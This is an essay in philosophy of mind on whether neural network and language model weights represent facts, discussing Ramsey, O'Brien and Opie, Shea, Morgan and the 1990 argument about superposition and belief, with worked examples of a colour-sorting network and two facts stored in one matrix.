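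One could reply that a network represents where the tower is by linking a representation of the tower to a representation of Paris, much as a line between two names on a diagram represents a connection. But the line represents a connection because someone reads the diagram, and the network sends activity through its link without reading it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of what content explains supports this division. He starts from the fact that learning and natural selection push systems to produce certain outcomes robustly. A system can do this by calculating with internal states that bear useful relations to features of the problem, and the content of those states helps explain why the calculation works. In brains, Shea locates these states in patterns of neural activity. If we apply this idea to a language model, the calculation operates on activations, and the weights determine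 how it proceeds.

Sprevak makes a stronger case for content. He argues that Ramsey confuses a theory of how states get their content with a theory of what makes them representations, although Ramsey's own book distinguishes the two. Reliable response may explain only how a state gets its content, and the state may count as a representation because of its wider role in explaining success. For example, we assume that cells in a person's visual cortex represent edges because this explains why the person's inferences about edges are correct.

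Sprevak is discussing receptors, but one could try the same argument with weights. A language model's answers about Paris are mostly true, and a list of its dispositions doesn't explain why. An obvious explanation is that its weights contain accurate information about Paris.

But success can also come from a good fit between two things when neither represents the other. A key opens a door because its shape fits the lock. If a locksmith changes the lock, the same key fails, just as the same weights would start to produce false answers if engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Nobody says that the key now misrepresents the lock. The model's answer would be false, and perhaps the activation behind it would be too, but it takes a further argument to show that the weights are also in error. Unlike the key, Sprevak's cells serve as a stand-in, since later processing uses their activity in place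 of the edge itself. In a language model, activations can have that role but weights can't, because only activations reach later layers.

The history of the weights looks more promising. Rupert describes an idea of Fred Dretske's about an animal that has learned to fetch a milking stool when a certain internal state is active. The behavior succeeded in the past because cows were there, and this explains why the state became connected to fetching the stool, even though the state's being about cows doesn't move the animal on any particular day. Dretske called this kind of cause a structuring cause, as opposed to the triggering cause that sets off the behavior. Similarly, the tower's location helps explain why a model's weights have the values they do. People saw the tower in Paris and wrote about it, and training adjusted the weights to fit what they wrote. A list of the model's present dispositions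 omits this history.

Ramsey's reply to Dretske would apply here too. Ramsey imagines planting a tree for its shade. The tree is there because its shadow depends on the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't represent where the sun is, since Ramsey uses it only as shade. So something isn't a representation just because its relation to the world explains why it is there. That history is part of the explanation, but we can describe it in causal terms.

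Ward proposes a test for when explanations of behavior should appeal to content. A directive state represents only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behavior. A person who intends to get to work may drive, or take the bus if the car won't start, and the intention explains what the two mornings have in common. Ward's examples do not include language models, but the test can be applied to one. Suppose a model working as an agent has to get a traveler to the Eiffel Tower. It books a train to Paris, or a flight if the trains are full. The same weights contribute in both cases, but the goal unifies the different behaviors, and the model takes this goal from its instructions and carries it in its activations. Even if some weights did pass the test, their content would be directive. They would represent something to be done rather than a fact, such as the tower's being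 in Paris.

An explanation that gives content to the weights might still do better, but these arguments show that the usual reasons for talking about content are easier to satisfy with activations. *The physics of representation* argues that representations in artificial neural networks do meet Ramsey's job description, and it bases its case on internal states that stand in systematic causal, informational and structural relationships with the world. Extending that case to weights would require showing that the weights do more than produce such states.

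### Kinds of representation and kinds of machine

Ramsey's larger conclusion from the book as a whole is that if the mind works like the neural networks under discussion, it has few or no representations, and perhaps no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. In a comment on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, Ramsey emphasizes that this conclusion is conditional. Ramsey doesn't claim that the mind does work this way, and allows that a reader who finds the conclusion crazy may take it as a reason to reject the networks as a model.

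Grush thinks the larger argument fails even as a conditional, because it confuses a classification of representations, such as tacit representations and internal models, with a classification of machines, such as symbolic programs and neural networks. Ramsey discusses internal models under symbolic programs and tacit representation under networks, which makes it look as though networks can have only the illegitimate kinds. But the kind of machine doesn't determine the kind of representation. Dennett's calculator and Cummins's chess program are both conventional machines, and people ascribed tacit or inexplicit information to both. Grush himself works on theories of motor control in which the brain uses an internal model, or emulator, although nothing in it resembles a symbolic program. Sprevak agrees that researchers throughout cognitive science commonly explain success by means of internal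 models.

This objection is strong, but it targets the conclusion about networks in general. Ramsey could accept all of it and still say that tacit representation is never genuine representation, whether in calculators or in language models. Piccinini's post separates the two issues by accepting the premise that tacit representation is not genuine while questioning every other premise of the book's main argument.

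Tonneau objects from the opposite direction, asking why Ramsey accepts any internal representations at all. On this view, pictures and maps represent because people use them to stand for things, and nobody inside the brain can do that. A simulation inside a brain therefore fails to represent for the same reason a receptor does. If Tonneau is right, nothing in a network is a representation, so weights and activations do not differ in that respect. Ramsey wants to avoid that outcome. Replying to Piccinini's readers, Ramsey describes the book as a defense of representation against "creeping deflationism", the trend toward counting virtually everything as a representational system. *Must cognition be representational?* (Ramsey 2017) later repeats the worry, arguing that scientists who define cognition in terms of representation encourage empty notions of representation, since every theory of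 cognition must then include representations.

### How much does the argument prove?

People who find Ramsey persuasive may conclude that the weights represent nothing, that they represent things only as a whole, or that describing them as representing is optional.

The argument doesn't support the idea that the weights represent only as a whole. If grounding an ability doesn't make something a representation, then grounding abilities doesn't make the full set of weights one either. The full set grounds more abilities than any part does, but a whole copy machine also grounds more abilities than its paper tray. Anyone who thinks the full set represents needs some other reason, and that reason might also apply to its parts.

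Talk of content could be optional in two senses. The first is that we could in principle describe the network without mentioning content. That is true of the weights, but it is also true of road maps, so it doesn't set weights apart. The second is that we would lose no explanation by dropping the talk, which is Ramsey's last premise. That premise looks right for explanations that appeal only to what the weights cause, but it is less secure for explanations that appeal to the weights' history or structure.

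Ramsey wants to conclude that the weights represent nothing, but the argument does not establish this. It does show that we cannot infer that a network represents a fact just because it can state it. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that weights encode knowledge and offers only the model's correct answers as evidence. But something that fails to qualify as a representation on one ground may qualify on another. Ramsey accepts that an internal model represents when a system uses it in place of the thing it models, so it would take a separate argument to show that a network's weights never work in that way.

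## Do weights represent by sharing the structure of what they are about?

The main positive argument that weights represent is that they are something like a map. O'Brien and Opie (2005) argue in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute* that training gives a network's weights a structure resembling that of its task, and that this resemblance explains why the network succeeds.

### How a map represents

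First-order resemblance, as O'Brien and Opie use the term, is the sharing of properties such as color or mass. They think it cannot explain how brains represent, because brain tissue does not take on most of the properties that people can think about. In second-order resemblance, the relations among the parts of one thing match the relations among the parts of another. A map resembles a city in this way, even though it does not look much like the city. If the library is between the school and the station, the library's dot on the map is between the other two dots.

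We can state the match more exactly. Let φ pair each part of the map with a place in the city. The map shares the city's structure in one respect if, for any parts a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(φ(a), φ(b))

where R is a relation among parts of the map, such as "is above", and S is a relation among places, such as "is north of". The match can be partial, since most maps distort or omit some relations.

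A structural representation must match the structure of what it represents, and the system must exploit that match, as a driver does when following a map. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some version of this view, including Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered*. So if weights are structural representations, they meet the job-description challenge by a standard Ramsey accepts.

### A network that sorts colors

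O'Brien and Opie's example is a network that Laakso and Cottrell designed to name the colors of cards. Each of its 61 input units receives the amount of light a card reflects at one wavelength, from 400 to 700 nanometers in steps of 5. The network has three hidden units and five output units, for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. After training on 523 cards, it agreed with normal human observers more than 90% of the time.

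The usual explanation of the network's success is that cards of the same color produce similar activations in the hidden units, so the output units can tell the colors apart. O'Brien and Opie think this leaves out the most important step. The hidden activations result from earlier processing, so their content can't have guided it; the weights did. On their account, a process counts as computation only if the contents of representations shape its course, so unless the weights have content, the network merely associates inputs with outputs.

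They first trained 20 networks on the task and compared the weights of every pair. The 190 correlations were scattered around zero, so the networks shared no simple pattern of weights. They then looked at fan-ins, their term for the list of weights on all the connections into one hidden unit. Each fan-in here has 61 weights, one for each wavelength.

For this step they used an easier problem, with about 25 cards each of red, green and blue. In the network they present, each fan-in, drawn as a curve, looks like the average spectrum of one color. The first hidden unit's fan-in resembles the average for blue, the second's the average for red, and the third's the average for green. φ pairs each weight in the "red" fan-in with the wavelength that its input unit measures. R holds between two weights when the first is larger than the second, and S holds between two wavelengths when red cards reflect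 more light at the first than at the second. Red cards reflect more light at 650 nanometers than at 450, and the weight for 650 is larger than the weight for 450.

The network also seems to use this match. A hidden unit's weighted inputs add up to

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

This sum, the dot product, is a common measure of similarity. For lists of a given size, it is largest when the two have the same shape. Suppose there were three wavelengths, short, medium and long, and the "red" unit's incoming weights were (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). A red card with the spectrum (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) would give 0.61, and a blue card with the spectrum (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) would give 0.19. The unit acts as a filter for red because its weights have the shape of a red spectrum.

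In a 1997 paper, Ramsey found no explanatory reason that "requires us to view the weights as representations". O'Brien and Opie believe they have supplied one, because the resemblance that gives the weights their content also makes the network work.

### Map or coin slot?

*The relational character of representational content* quotes an earlier chapter, O'Brien and Opie's *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004), which says that a theory of representation must explain both how a vehicle gets its content and how the system interprets the vehicle. O'Brien and Opie use resemblance to explain how the vehicle gets its content. In the color network, the explanation of how the system interprets it would have to come from the dot product.

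It is not obvious that weights represent things by sharing their structure. A coin sorter's slot for quarters works by matching their shape, but it doesn't represent them. One might reply that a fan-in matches an average that no single card needs to have. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, discusses a similar idea of John Haugeland's. No two views of a friend's face are alike, but something behind them stays constant, and a system that has adjusted to it without ever detecting it directly could count as representing it. However, an old shoe has also adjusted to the average of many steps without representing a foot.

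Simms offers a better comparison, using a toy car that Robert Cummins described. As the car drives through a maze, it pulls a card through itself, and the shape of the card turns the steering axle. The card works much like a map of the maze, though nothing in the car reads it. Simms suggests that a network similarly applies its weights to an input, and that the resulting activation is like the "you are here" arrow on a map.

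The car's card carries the layout of turns that the car has not yet reached, so it can guide the car without any signal from the maze. The color network, by contrast, uses its weights only to compare them with a spectrum that is already present. That makes a fan-in more like a coin slot than like the card, although this would not apply to a network that used its weights to work out something about absent colors.

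Simms also uses the map to answer Ramsey's complaint that no part of the weights ever operates separately. Maps are holistic, Simms says, so we shouldn't expect to use one part at a time. But a driver can consult one corner of a map and ignore the rest. Maps are holistic in how they get their content, since each dot has its meaning through its place among the others, and that is compatible with using the parts separately.

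### Does the match hold in other networks?

Townsend (2023) points out that O'Brien and Opie show only one network, which has exactly as many hidden units as colors. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis they supervised, Townsend trained new networks to sort five colors. With five hidden units, only some fan-ins resembled an average spectrum. With two, three, four or 25, none clearly did, and some had erratic shapes.

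This mismatch is to be expected, because a network sorts colors by responding to the differences between them. If all the cards reflect a lot of light at some wavelength, the average spectra are high there, but a large weight there would not help to separate the colors. And if there are only two hidden units for five colors, each unit has to help with several. Townsend suggests that the average spectra may be spread across the fan-ins in complicated combinations. That may be true, but then the example loses the simple match that made it persuasive.

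The networks did share the structure of their task, but the clear evidence of this was in their activations. Townsend found that the average activations for the colors were arranged in very similar ways across networks of different sizes, and that this arrangement closely matched an independent description of how the colors are related.

A more abstract match would do little to support the claim that weights represent, because such matches are easy to find. If we rank twenty books by height and twenty countries by population, then pair them in order, the books share the structure of the countries, with "is taller than" matching "has more people than". The books would match twenty mountains of different heights just as well. With millions of weights and a free choice of relations, someone could find a match to almost anything. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea raises a related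 doubt about Ruth Millikan's theory of content, asking whether the structural matches it requires explain anything substantive.

The requirement that the system exploit the match is supposed to exclude the bookshelf, but whether weights meet it is hard to test. Scrambling the weights in a fan-in would destroy both the match and the network's performance, but this would ruin almost any network, whether or not its weights resembled anything. A useful test would have to change the match while keeping the network's other causal features as similar as possible.

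### Thermometers and plants

Morgan raises a different problem, which would remain even if the weights matched their domain and the network exploited the match. Ramsey counts structural representations as representations, but not receptors, which are states that merely respond reliably to something. Morgan argues that whatever meets the conditions for one also meets the conditions for the other.

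O'Brien and Opie's own example of second-order resemblance is a mercury thermometer. A longer column of mercury goes with a higher temperature, so relations among lengths match relations among temperatures. But the column also responds reliably to temperature, which makes it a receptor. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* similarly argues that maps and liquid thermometers belong to the same kind, although maps are much more complex. Even a cell that is either on or off has a minimal structure, since its two states match the presence and absence of an edge.

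Morgan finds structural representations in plants too. A plant's internal clock goes through stages that match the times of day, and the plant uses them to time its activities. Light sets the clock, so the clock is also a receptor. Morgan concludes that structural representations may be genuine, but that nothing about them is distinctively mental. In Morgan's view, they seem mental because people confuse them with the mental models used in memory and imagination, which can operate when the thing they model is absent.

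Trained weights don't fit this argument perfectly, because they don't respond to the current input. But they did respond to the domain during training, so one could think of them as very slow receptors. If Morgan is right, O'Brien and Opie could show that weights represent without showing that the weights hold knowledge, since a plant's clock represents in the same sense.

Morgan agrees with part of their case. Much connectionist research assumes that a trained network embodies the abstract structure of its task domain, and Morgan credits Shagrir, as well as Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, with ably defending this reply to Ramsey. The reply counts against Ramsey's claim that networks rarely contain structural representations, but it doesn't settle whether weights are structural representations, because a network could embody the structure of its domain in its activations instead.

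### Clusters or weights?

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that philosophers need to be explicit about which things in a network carry content. Shea proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters of activations. If each hidden unit is treated as one dimension of a space, every input produces a point in that space. After training, the points often fall into groups, and each group represents a property that its inputs share and that matters for the task.

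On this approach, weights make poor vehicles because two networks that learn the same task usually end up with different weights. Their activations may still form the same clusters, which can explain why both succeed. Clusters also help explain how a network handles new inputs. When a new input falls into an existing cluster, the network treats it like the examples it has already learned. If the input lacks the property that those examples share, the network has misrepresented it. A weight stays fixed from one input to the next, so it has no comparable way to represent one input correctly and misrepresent another.

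Shea doesn't think the relations between clusters matter for their content, which is where this view differs from O'Brien and Opie's account of activations. Townsend thinks the consistent arrangement of the colors counts against Shea. But the arrangement could be consistent even if the output units don't use it, so this evidence isn't decisive.

O'Brien and Opie could reply that clusters are only products, and that whatever produces them must have content. But the cause of a representation need not be a representation. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* makes a related argument about learning, using connectionist networks to reject the assumption that content must explain how a new representation develops. Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a basic network's memory of its training as "implicit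 in its disposition" to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and reserves "representations" for distributed patterns of activation. *What the hell is a representation anyway* applies the distinction between vehicle and content to research on AI systems, and the candidate vehicles it names are also activations, or regions and directions in activation space.

### The structure of a birth date

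Colors form a system in which orange is closer to red than to blue, but many of the facts that people expect a language model to know have, taken alone, very little structure for weights to share. For example, the fact that Marie Curie was born on November 7, 1867 relates one thing to another, and so does the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A structure that matched one fact would match the other equally well, so something besides resemblance would have to make the structure about Curie.

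*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* argues that predication, or saying something about something, is a form of structural representation. If so, even a single fact could be represented structurally. But the representation would presumably need one part for Curie and another for the date, in a suitable relation, and a network's weights may not divide into such parts.

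Even an arbitrary fact can be represented by shared structure. A map can show Toronto's position, though nobody could work it out from the positions of other cities. A timeline could likewise show Curie's birth by placing it after some births and before others. For weights to work like a timeline, they would need a part for each person, an order among those parts that matched the order of births, and some process that used the order, perhaps to determine which of two people was older.

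A model could answer questions about birth dates without weights that share the structure of the calendar. It could use one table that pairs each name with a code and a second that turns each code into a date. The answers would still be right if we assigned the codes at random, so they don't depend on the order of the codes. If a language model recalls Curie's birthday in this way, its weights may link her name to the date, but they do not represent the date by resembling it.

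The difference also affects how a network handles new cases. A network that shares the structure of the colors can sort a card it has never seen, because similar spectra usually belong to the same color. Knowing Curie's birthday doesn't help a network work out anyone else's. As Shea says of basic networks, to a first approximation the right output for one region of inputs gives no information about the right output for another. O'Brien and Opie's explanation of success therefore has much less to explain when the task is to recall unrelated facts.

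Most facts are somewhere in between. Curie's 1903 Nobel Prize narrows down the year of birth but not the day. The Eiffel Tower's location is partly arbitrary, since it could have been built elsewhere, but anything in Paris is also in France and north of Lyon.

Language models add a further difficulty even for systematic domains. In an MLP layer, each row of the matrices A and G forms a dot product with the layer's input, as a fan-in does. The color network's inputs are measurements of light, so weights that resemble typical inputs also resemble something in the world. But an MLP layer's input is a vector that earlier layers computed. A row that resembled the typical vector for the Eiffel Tower would resemble another state of the model. It would share structure with the tower's surroundings only if that vector's relations to other vectors already shared that structure.

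## Can facts be told apart when they share the same weights?

A network can link Marie Curie to a date without its weights resembling either, and that link might still be a separate item, like an entry in an address book. But a network normally uses the same weights for many facts. According to a well-known argument from 1990, this means that no fact is stored as a separate item.

### What superposition is

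Tim van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines superposition as the representation of multiple contents "over the same space" and treats it as the essence of distributed representation. A rough analogy is a recording of two people talking at once. A single wave carries both voices at every moment, so nobody could cut the tape into one piece for each speaker.

In full superposition, as van Gelder defines it, one state of the resources represents all the contents together. This takes more than overlapping parts. Lists of features for dogs and cats might share "has fur" but differ elsewhere, so some features would still tell them apart. Van Gelder's *Distributed vs. local representation* gives weights as a standard case of full superposition, since a single set of them links many inputs to many outputs. The definition covers nearly all the usual examples of distributed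 representation, but according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, it does not always separate neural networks from symbolic systems.

Researchers who study the insides of language models also use the word "superposition". A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for such research, treats superposition and composition as two different ideas that people fail to distinguish when they talk about "distributed representation".

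### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that superposition conflicts with the ordinary view of belief. In this view, which they call propositional modularity, beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help to cause other beliefs and behavior.

A state is semantically interpretable if it has content, like the belief that there is a dog nearby. It is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it without gaining or losing others. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

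One belief can also have an effect while another has none. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. When he draws that conclusion, people ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether one belief, the other, or both led him to it.

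Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labeled links to concepts. A researcher can delete one node and leave the rest unchanged, and a search of the memory may finish without activating the node for "Cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if the best models of human memory turn out to be networks of a certain kind, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. The networks must distribute information widely, have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and model thinking itself rather than the hardware that carries it out. Few people offer language models as theories of human thinking, so this conclusion about human belief doesn't depend on how language models work. But if shared weights rule out separate facts in general, they rule them out in language models too.

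### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, called Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It judges whether each of 16 propositions is true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Each proposition is encoded as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" is 11000011, for example, and "fur" is 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

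If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights. If a 0 also leaves its input unit inactive, between 28 and 44 of them carry a signal when the network judges any one of the sixteen propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of the network represents any particular proposition. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" helped cause a given answer.

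They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anyone could point to the added node. Networks A and B differ in many weights, but Ramsey and colleagues say these differences do not correspond systematically to separate beliefs. They call it "quite senseless" to ask which features encode the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues also make an argument that Jerry Fodor suggested to them. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it is suitable for law-like generalizations. "Remembers that dogs have fur" seems projectable, since psychologists can generalize about who will remember what they hear. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Yet Ramsey and colleagues find no projectable feature that these networks share at the level of units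 and weights. They may be looking for similarity at the wrong level. Two computers can hold the same sentence in different formats at different addresses, and we still generalize about computers that hold it.

The coding of the propositions also makes Network B a poor example. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and no other feature's code has a 1 in either of the first two places. The eight connections from those two input units therefore carry a signal for "Fish have eggs" and for none of the other sixteen propositions. Setting all eight weights to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. The effect on "Fish have eggs" is less clear, because the remaining input would closely resemble the one for "Fish have fins". But the question makes sense, and an experiment would settle it. A different code would remove this quirk, so the quirk does not refute the general argument.

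Critics also complained that such networks were too small, could not generalize, and could not learn one proposition at a time as people do. (Language models are now so much larger that the objection about size no longer holds.) Ramsey and colleagues replied that they didn't have to defend the networks, since their thesis was conditional. They added that Network A does generalize, because it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false without having been trained on either.

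The codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas each contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills contain two. A network could therefore judge all sixteen propositions correctly with a simple rule: answer "true" for dogs and cats when the feature's code has at least four 1s, and for fish when it has fewer. The same rule gives the right answers about cats' legs, cats' scales and the eggs of fish. Network A may work differently, but its task does not require it to store sixteen separate items. A network that has to recall unrelated birth dates has no such shortcut. If Network A lacks separate items, that may be due more to the simplicity of its task than to the sharing of its weights.

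### The search for a hidden code

Some critics suspected that the networks do store propositions separately, but in a way that is hard to see. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a hidden but discrete code, and that if someone found such a code, "our argument would be seriously undermined". They insist only that their critics must show that one is likely. This makes the dispute partly empirical, and attempts to edit single facts in language models are one way to investigate it.

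Other critics proposed that a network's individual beliefs are the activation patterns of its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (out of 100). These numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activations. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without having thought about it today. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, so it could not hold thousands of beliefs at once in this way.

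Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a third option, that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last but deny that they can act separately in the way that Clouseau's beliefs can. The same weights ground the dispositions concerning the hotel and the train, so Ramsey and colleagues see no sense in saying that only one disposition played a part in an inference.

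This reply assumes that two dispositions with the same causal basis cannot make separate contributions. A layer small enough to work out by hand shows that they can.

### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose that a layer has to store the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Colosseum is in Rome. Each landmark has a key and each city has a value:

Eiffel Tower: k₁ = (1, 0), Paris: v₁ = (1, 0)

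Colosseum: k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), Rome: v₂ = (0, 1)

A simple way to store a pair is to multiply the value by the key. The product vkᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in v times the j-th number in k. Adding the products for the two facts gives the layer's weights:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To recall a fact, the layer multiplies W by a key:

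Wk₁ = (1, 0.6)

Wk₂ = (0.6, 1)

The first number in each result is the score for Paris, and the second is the score for Rome. Paris scores higher for the Eiffel Tower and Rome scores higher for the Colosseum, so both answers are right. The 0.6 is crosstalk, or interference from the other fact. It appears because the two keys are similar, and it equals their inner product, k₁ · k₂.

We can also remove one fact exactly. Subtracting v₂k₂ᵀ from W leaves the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are the weights the layer would have had if we had never stored the Colosseum fact. The Eiffel Tower's key now gives (1, 0), with no crosstalk. The Colosseum's key still gives a nonzero output, (0.6, 0), which is a weak signal for Paris.

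This example is slightly simplified, because each fact has its own row of W. The facts share weights if we choose other values. Let Paris be (0.8, 0.6) and Rome be (−0.6, 0.8), with the same keys. The rows of W are then (0.44, −0.48) and (1.08, 0.64). The 0.44 is the sum of 0.8 from the Eiffel Tower and −0.36 from the Colosseum, but nobody could tell this from the number alone. The layer still gives the right answer a score of 1 and the wrong one 0.6, and subtracting the Colosseum's product still removes that fact exactly.

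For any question q, the layer's output is

Wq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂

Each fact contributes to the extent that its key matches the question. If q is at right angles to the Colosseum's key, then k₂ · q is zero and the fact about the Colosseum contributes nothing, even though the layer uses weights that help store it.

Forster and Saidel attack the same assumption in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They take the 1990 argument to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else encoded in them is active too, and they present a counterexample. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Egan describes the counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

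One objection to counterexamples of this kind is that nothing in them is both distributed and discrete. The weights in the matrix are physical parts of the layer, but they work for both facts together. The products v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ make separate contributions, but they aren't parts that anyone could point to. The word processor is different, because each memory address holds a piece of just one sentence. But Ramsey and colleagues did not require a separate place for each belief. They counted a scattered sentence as discrete because someone could erase it alone, and someone could also erase either fact in the layer alone.

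### Which facts did someone store?

A more serious difficulty is that the same weights fit other lists of facts. The original W, with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), is also equal to

(1, 0.6)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 0.8)(0, 1)ᵀ

On this description, the layer pairs the key (1, 0) with the value (1, 0.6) and the key (0, 1) with the value (0, 0.8). The Colosseum's key does not appear. These keys are at right angles, so there is no crosstalk, and the 0.6 that looked like interference is now part of the value stored with (1, 0).

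There are infinitely many such lists. If the columns of V are the values and the columns of K are the keys, then W = VKᵀ. For every invertible matrix M, it is also true that

W = (VM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. Each M gives a list of keys and values that adds up to exactly the same weights.

The matrix alone therefore doesn't determine which pairs someone stored, but the matrix and the keys in use together can. Suppose that earlier layers send (1, 0) when a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) when it mentions the Colosseum. With those keys, only the original values for Paris and Rome add up to W. If the layer stored three facts with two-number keys, knowing the keys would not be enough, because many different sets of values would add up to W.

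Keys in a real network are also less uniform. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994), a review of Andy Clark's *Associative Engines*, recounts Smolensky's example of a network that represents coffee in different situations. The network has no single pattern for coffee, because each pattern depends partly on the context. If the Eiffel Tower's key varies in this way, the fact about its location has many keys. Recall can tolerate some variation. For example, the key (0.96, 0.28) gives (0.96, 0.8), so Paris still has the larger value, though by a smaller margin.

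This gives some support to the view that weights represent separate facts. Adding one fact to a matrix can change every number in it, so the widespread differences between Networks A and B do not show that the added proposition has no encoding of its own. But the weights do not represent the Eiffel Tower's location by themselves. At most, they do so in combination with the keys that the rest of the network sends.

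Skeptics can argue that the facts are not in the matrix, because the matrix is compatible with endless lists of facts. This is a better argument than the one about scattered information. However, Morgan's point about stored symbols applies here too. What a string of binary digits represents also depends on how a program uses it, and few people conclude that such strings never represent anything. Skeptics have to explain why this dependence disqualifies weights but not symbols.

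The choice of list also affects what counts as an error. The output (1, 0.6) is either an inaccurate recall of Paris or an exact recall of something else, and the weights don't determine which. If a representation has to be capable of error, whatever determines the stored values also determines whether the layer has made one.

Even a complete record of how each proposition changed the weights need not reveal parts with separate functions. Plain backpropagation, like the delta rule, changes each weight in proportion to the sending unit's output. The changes that one proposition causes in Network A's first set of weights therefore add up to a single product of the form vkᵀ, where the key k is the proposition's input code. The final weights in this set are the random starting weights plus one such product for each proposition in training. With a complete training log, one could calculate the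 share due to "Dogs have fur". But subtracting that share would disturb the answers to similar inputs. It also would not produce the network that training without "Dogs have fur" would have produced, because later corrections depended on that share.

### Clusters and counterfactuals

Clark counts superpositional storage among the attractions of neural networks but denies that it threatens beliefs. One reply is that a belief may correspond to a group of hidden activations. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark imagines a network in which a distinct region of activation space represents the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. Clark says it is unclear in what sense this network would lack an inner item corresponding to the belief.

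Clusters could also answer the complaint about projectability. If networks with different weights share clusters, as they do on Shea's account, a cluster could be a real kind that is visible only at a level above units and weights. Thornton (1994) recounts in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* that cluster analyses by Jeffrey Elman and others seemed to link that level to the symbolic one.

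But clusters of activations do not last any longer than single activations, so the kangaroo example counts against them too. Each proposition also may not have its own cluster. Network A only has to separate true from false, so "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" could easily fall into the same cluster. Clark also doubts that regions in a single network will match familiar beliefs. Brain damage can split everyday abilities, such as recognizing faces, in ways that nobody would have predicted from ordinary talk about the mind. Clark concludes that when we ascribe a belief, we are commenting on the skills of a whole organism, and that the belief may have no localized counterpart inside it.

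Clark's *Associative Engines* adopts a similar view from Dennett, who counts a system as a believer if people can reliably predict its behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Clark adds that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must have conscious experiences that involve its concepts. Stich objects in his review that a cat probably can't make such a judgment, though many people would insist that it has beliefs.

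If beliefs belong to whole systems, it is harder to say which belief caused an action. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark answers by asking what would have happened without the belief. For example, someone sees a car crash and calls for help. They would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but they would have called even without believing that cats have fur, so the first belief was a cause of the call and the second was not.

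Stich uses Clouseau to show where Clark's test fails. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying. If Clouseau hadn't had that belief, the belief about the hotel might have come to mind and led to the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then not count as a cause under Clark's test, although it was one.

The formula for recall gives a better test, at least for a simple layer. We can find out whether a stored item contributed on some occasion by calculating how closely its key matched the question, without considering what would have happened otherwise. One version of the question might match the key for the train and be at right angles to the key for the hotel, while another might do the reverse. Clouseau's two routes to the conclusion would then be distinct even if both beliefs used all the same weights. This test is harder to apply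 in a network with several layers, because contributions no longer simply add up.

### Does ordinary talk of belief require separate parts?

Some philosophers think the 1990 argument goes wrong earlier, in its assumption about what people mean by "belief". Egan grants that many networks have no separate part for each proposition. This would show that the representation of a proposition has no effects only if a representation had to be a separate part to have effects, and Egan finds no argument for that in the 1990 paper.

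Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anemia. In molecular genetics, the gene has a distinct role as the cause of the disease. The complex chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene does nothing. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in psychology without being discrete in the theory of networks.

Egan holds that people ordinarily assume beliefs are internal causes of behavior but assume almost nothing about how they work. Children can explain behavior using beliefs and desires by about age six, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about the mechanism. This view differs from behaviorism because the cause must be internal, so a robot that Martians controlled remotely would not act on beliefs of its own, however human it seemed.

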